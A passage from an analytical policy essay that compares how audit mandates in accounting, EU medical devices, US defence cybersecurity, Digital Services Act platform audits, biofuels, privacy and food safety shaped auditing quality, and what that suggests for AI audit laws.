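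The effect of mandates on frontier AI auditing is also unclear. Outside assessors gained much better access to developers in 2026, before any American audit requirement took effect but after several legislatures had tried to create one. A mandate isn't always necessary, since NIST's face recognition tests matured over two decades without one.

Since the number of firms says little about their quality, a better test of maturity would use five measures:

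- how many auditors would pass an inspection of their work
- what share of audits test the same requirement in the same way
- how often two auditors of the same system reach the same conclusion
- how often clients replace an auditor after an unfavourable report
- what share of the recommended repairs companies have made a year later

Nobody publishes all five for AI or for any of the fields below, but older mandates provide evidence on some of them.

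### Company accounts

American financial auditing has the longest record. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant, and its registration rules took effect about two months after it became law. Accountants were plentiful by then, and most large listed companies already hired them, but the profession had no binding list of what an auditor had to check.

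This gap became public in December 1938, when a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins came to light. Its president had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, mainly drugs in warehouses and money owed by customers. The auditors, from Price Waterhouse, had examined the paperwork but had not inspected the stock or written to customers to confirm the debts, and accepted practice did not require them to. In 1939 the accountants' professional body made both steps standard. Its members approved a general set of auditing standards in 1948, 15 years after the mandate.

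The mandate probably helped, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, created in 1934, investigated the fraud and pressed the profession to change. But the scandal may have mattered more than the mandate, because a similar fraud at a company that had hired its auditors voluntarily would also have embarrassed the profession. The mandate also did not by itself lead to public supervision of auditors, which Congress added only in 2002, after Enron.

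### Medical devices and defence contractors

The EU has required outside certification of riskier medical devices since the 1990s. Manufacturers chose among competing certifiers, called notified bodies, and some were not strict. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited the company eight times, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or the implants.

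After the scandal, the EU passed a stricter regulation in 2017 and made every notified body apply again for approval. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had been approved, fewer than half the number that had operated under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. Thousands of older certificates were due to expire in May 2024, which could have taken safe devices off the market. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign a contract with it by that September.

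The EU had allowed four years before the requirement took effect, but the assessors, known as notified bodies, spent much of that time getting their own approval. A long delay helps less than it seems to if assessors can't start work until near the end.

The US Defense Department is taking a similar risk with cybersecurity. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements. At first they vouched for their own compliance, but the department doubted their answers and announced an outside certification scheme in 2019. After a redesign, it published final rules for the scheme in October 2024. It estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need a certificate from an outside assessor. It plans to require these certificates more widely in new contracts from November 2026.

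In late 2025, fewer than 100 organisations were authorised to carry out these assessments. A certificate lasts three years, so 76,000 companies would need about 25,000 assessments a year. With 100 organisations, each would have to complete about 250 a year, or one every working day. The department eased the problem by phasing in the requirement over several years as it awarded contracts, which gives assessors time to hire. The 110 requirements had existed for years, which shows that a field can have a detailed standard and still lack enough assessors.

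### Europe's audits of large platforms

The closest precedent for a general AI audit law is the EU's Digital Services Act, because the services it covers depend on algorithms. It requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the services covered by these rules in August 2026. The three have until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, so the mandate will soon cover ChatGPT, one of the best-known AI products.

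*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains how audits work under Article 37. The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have technical expertise and no conflict of interest, and may not keep the same client indefinitely. Auditors can demand data, documents and access to staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments, rights that New York's hiring auditors did not have.

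The auditor judges each obligation separately and must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute certainty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

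The European Commission adopted its detailed audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), in October 2023, after the first audited period had begun. The regulation deliberately set no standard definitions, methods or benchmarks, so that auditors could develop approaches suited to each platform. According to Zornetta, large audit firms objected during the consultation that leaving the criteria to auditors would make results harder to compare and could weaken auditors' independence. Although these firms stood to earn the audit fees, they complained about missing standards much as BSA had in New York.

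### How auditors coped in the first round

There were enough auditors. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round of DSA audits. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, most of the firms' experience was in financial and sustainability auditing, which did not necessarily prepare them to judge how a platform works in practice.

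In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the reports published in late 2024 on four platforms to see how auditors had tested the same obligations at different companies.

| Obligation | YouTube, audited by EY | Facebook and Instagram, audited by EY | TikTok, audited by KPMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service selects what they see | Compared the recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
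| Show minors no advertising based on profiles of them | Reported that the service sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Did not examine how the service determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
| Target no advertising with sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that advertisers were responsible under their contracts | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

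EY used different tests for the first obligation at two of its clients, so methods varied within a firm as well as between firms. Solarova and colleagues also found that auditors gave negative conclusions when they admitted that they could not test something, and positive ones when they made claims without supporting figures. An auditor who wants to please a client could conclude that it is better to make unsupported claims than to admit what it could not test. The confidential versions of the reports may contain better evidence, but users and researchers cannot see it.

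Better methods existed outside the accounting firms. Researchers can create accounts that imitate users, vary one characteristic at a time and record what the platform shows each account. One such study found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read TikTok's description of its explanations would have missed this. Researchers had a usable method that the auditors had not adopted, whereas the prematurity argument usually treats methods as either available or missing.

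Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, blames the auditors more than the rules. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded opinions on how to interpret the law, and EY's stated audit criteria mostly repeated the DSA's text. Where the DSA used a vague word, EY relied on Meta's definition. Facebook could therefore define "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours and pass an audit against that limit. Campaigners had complained that users who switched off profile-based recommendations had to keep doing so, but EY did not flag this.

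Zornetta puts more of the blame on the Commission, because the lack of benchmarks lets companies set the criteria by which auditors judge them. Holznagel replies that the law itself is the benchmark, and that auditors should give their own interpretation of it even if they disagree, as lower courts do. Both are partly right. Without waiting for a technical standard, an auditor can reasonably decide that a setting that keeps switching itself off is not a real choice. But if 19 companies may each define "timely", comparing their results is nearly pointless until somebody sets a common limit.

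Auditors also left out some of the most important questions. At Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 obligations that the Commission was investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised this approach because the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert thinks the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel found no provision of the act that allowed auditors to skip these obligations.

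FTI Consulting, which audited X, did not follow the group's advice. It used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear, and it was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced the risks it posed to society. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment. FTI worked under the same rules as the other firms and without better benchmarks, so the immaturity of auditing did not force the others to be so cautious. X may have complied less than other platforms, which would explain some of the difference.

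X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the open investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation. Of the 19 original services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert infers that X wanted a more deferential auditor. That motive is unproven, but these events fit BSA's warning about auditor shopping better than anything in New York's record does.

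### What changed by the third round

Results looked better in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and compares conclusions on individual obligations across the two years. Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Overall opinions hardly changed, because a single failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, a figure that also appears in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's Dutch magazine, Compact. In the first round, 18 of 19 services received adverse or qualified opinions, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*.

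The fall from 11% to 6% is weaker evidence of progress than it appears. Each year's three percentages add up to 100, so they seem to exclude obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion. Suppose an auditor assesses 100 obligations at a platform and gives 80 positive conclusions, ten positive with comments and ten negative. The next year nothing changes at the platform, but the auditor withholds conclusions on five of the ten failures. The negative share falls from 10% to about 5%, and the positive share rises to 84%. Something like this happened at X, where KPMG gave no negative conclusions in the second round, after FTI had given several in the first. Four services were also new to the second round, so the two years don't cover quite the same group.

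Some of the detail suggests that auditors weren't simply becoming more lenient. Platforms must tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to contest it, and negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. The duty is easy to test, because the auditor can check whether the message went out and what it contained. Negative conclusions on the rules for recommender systems, which select what users see, fell from between 13% and 25% to zero. Platforms had begun disclosing the main factors these systems use, although many still gave too little detail about how much each factor counts.

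Audit practice improved a little. Most second-round reports included a table of results for every obligation, which had been uncommon the year before. But auditors still described their tests inconsistently and had no common approach to assessing whether platforms protected minors. KPMG, which reported these faults, was reviewing its own audits along with those of other firms, so it had little reason to exaggerate them.

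The most useful change was the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which advise platforms not to rely solely on the age that users state. A year earlier, EY had accepted reliance on stated age at Facebook and Instagram for a related rule on advertising. The guidelines are not binding, but Compact expected auditors to use them as a benchmark and platforms to explain any departure.

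Companies appear to have responded. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most now compared their protection of children with the guidelines, although some third-round reports were still unpublished at that point, 1 December 2026. But Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant for the second year running.

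It is unclear how often audits lead platforms to fix problems. KPMG found that platforms had made short-term corrections to their handling of illegal content, but saw limited evidence that these lasted. By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations and concluded three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine of €120 million for X. The Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the audits contributed.

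### Biofuels, privacy and food

Other mandates suggest that public authorities can improve auditing after a weak start. In *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, Faveri and Auld (2023) compared four systems for a workshop at Carleton University in Canada.

The EU's rules on biofuels come closest to the path that supporters of early mandates describe. Under a 2009 law, producers had to arrange independent audits for their fuel to count towards national targets or qualify for financial support. The Commission approved private certification schemes to organise the audits, starting with seven in 2011 and reaching 19 by 2014. It then tightened its supervision, and from 2015 schemes had to name their audit organisations and the bodies that accredited them. By 2022, they also had to train auditors and check that their training was up to date. Small farmers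 could be audited as a group or use standard emissions figures, which kept costs down.

However, some schemes had spent heavily on consulting environmental groups and other interested parties, and they now had to compete with cheaper rivals, often led by industry, that aimed only to meet the EU's minimum. Supervision improved the auditors' training but did not make the schemes more ambitious.

The two privacy cases differ mainly in who writes the criteria. European law requires companies to assess certain risky uses of personal data but leaves much of the assessment's content open, so an assessor can compete by asking easier questions. Faveri and Auld found that in Canada the privacy commissioner sets the criteria, and assessors can compete on price but not by weakening the test. This has kept standards stable without raising them. Neither system generally requires an outside auditor, so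 both are better evidence about criteria than about the supply of auditors.

Canada's food safety rules, in force since 2019, require about 50,000 businesses to control hazards such as contamination. Inspectors can consider private audits when they decide which businesses to visit, but the government does little to shape how auditors work. Supermarkets and other large buyers have often demanded more than the law requires, which supports BSA's view that customers can raise standards. These demands have also led to overlapping audits of suppliers for different buyers, a problem that an industry effort to recognise common standards has not fully solved.

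Workshop participants disagreed about what this meant for AI. Some with experience in regulation warned that strict rules in a new market could provoke resistance and push out small firms. Others wanted to start with something imperfect and improve it. Participants also heard that some firms were turning down AI auditing work because nobody had settled what to examine or what counted as passing. In those cases, demand already existed and the lack of criteria was limiting supply.

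### Which features helped

The table compares the rules as they stood when each system began or changed, except where it gives a later date.

| System | Enforcement | Defined criteria | Access rights | Oversight of auditors | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts, 1933 | Regulator can block a sale of securities | Few auditing rules until 1939 | Company must open its books to get a clean opinion | Mostly the profession itself until 2002 | About 2 months |
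| EU medical devices, 2017 rules | No certificate, no sale | Detailed legal requirements | Technical files and unannounced visits | National authorities, with EU experts | 4 years, then extended for existing devices |
| US defence cybersecurity | No certificate, no contract | 110 security requirements | Documents, interviews and tests | Accreditation under the Defense Department | About 2 years from the final rules |
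| EU platform audits | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | Few at first; guidelines on minors from 2025 | Data, systems, staff and premises | No dedicated body | About 2 years to the first reports |
| EU biofuels | Uncertified fuel does not count towards targets | Emissions and land-use limits | Records and site checks | Commission approval of schemes, stricter from 2015 | About 2 years to the first approved schemes |
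| EU data protection | Fines and bans on processing | Left largely open | Depends on the contract | Mostly private certificates | 2 years |
| Canadian privacy | Regulator can audit after complaints | Set by the regulator | Depends on the contract | Mostly private certificates | Phased in from 2001 |
| Canadian food safety | Licence and inspections | Hazard plan required; audit rules private | Set by private schemes | Mostly private | About 7 months, longer for some small firms |

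Auditing improved most clearly where a public authority looked at early results and changed the rules. The Commission did this with biofuel schemes and, more narrowly, with the protection of minors online. American accountants changed their practice after McKesson & Robbins under pressure from a regulator. In all three cases, the authority learned something from the early audits that it might not have known beforehand. Facebook's 72-hour limit, which became public only through an audit report, is a small example.

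Bottlenecks occurred where enforcement was strong and many companies were regulated, especially when assessors needed approval before they could begin. Medical device makers could not sell without a certificate, so a shortage of notified bodies threatened the supply of devices and the EU postponed its deadlines. The DSA avoided this because only about two dozen services needed an audit and large accounting firms could start at once, but nobody had checked whether those firms could test an algorithm. Letting assessors start without careful approval can prevent a queue, but it risks poor audits.

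The race to the bottom was most likely where companies could choose their auditor and influence the criteria. The European privacy rules and the first DSA audits allowed both. Precise criteria reduce the danger, but they can exclude what matters most. For example, TÜV India audited a facility in the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh against a code of conduct that did not cover structural safety. The building later collapsed, in 2013, killing 1,134 workers.

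A long lead time had no consistent effect. The EU gave medical device makers four years and still had to extend the deadline, while platforms had about two years and received their audits on time, with a few exceptions. How governments used the time mattered more. The device rules might have worked if governments had approved notified bodies before the manufacturers' four years began, as California is partly doing with AI auditors. New York combined a short lead time with vague coverage, few access rights, no oversight of auditors and weak enforcement, so its disappointing results don't show what a well-designed mandate would do.

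### Two readings of the same history

People who want to wait can point out that none of these mandates quickly produced good audits by itself. American accountants took 15 years to agree on general standards, and the EU twice delayed its device rules. Platform auditors asked for benchmarks before they started, did not get them, and then used their clients' definitions. People who want to wait could argue that the improvements came from scandals, guidelines and oversight, and that a government could have provided the guidelines and oversight before forcing anybody to pay for an audit. Meanwhile, a cautious way of working that critics now have to change spread among the large accounting firms.

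Supporters of early mandates can answer that regulators wrote better rules because audits had shown them where the old ones were weak, and that companies took part because they had to. Before the DSA, outsiders had no general right to inspect a platform's systems, and X could not have received an unfavourable compulsory audit that the public could read. The guidelines on minors also came two years after the first audited period began, which is faster than the usual three years for an international standard.

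The first reading is stronger on what mandates do alone, and the second on how regulators learn. Neither side can show how fast auditing would have matured without the law. A fair test would introduce the audit requirement at different times for similar companies. For example, a government could require a randomly chosen half of 200 hiring-software vendors to have an audit in the first year. It could then have a second auditor repeat a sample of the audits, and compare the two groups' software before the other half had to be audited. This would separate the effect of the mandate from that of scandals and customer demand, which would affect both halves alike. However, vendors in the second half might start to prepare early.

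Until somebody runs such a test, the number of companies a new AI mandate covers is probably the best guide to which problem it will face first. A law that covers thousands of employers risks a queue for audits like the one for medical device certificates. A law on frontier developers is more likely, as with the DSA, to leave auditors dependent on a few powerful clients. Those clients can replace an auditor after a critical report, as X did.
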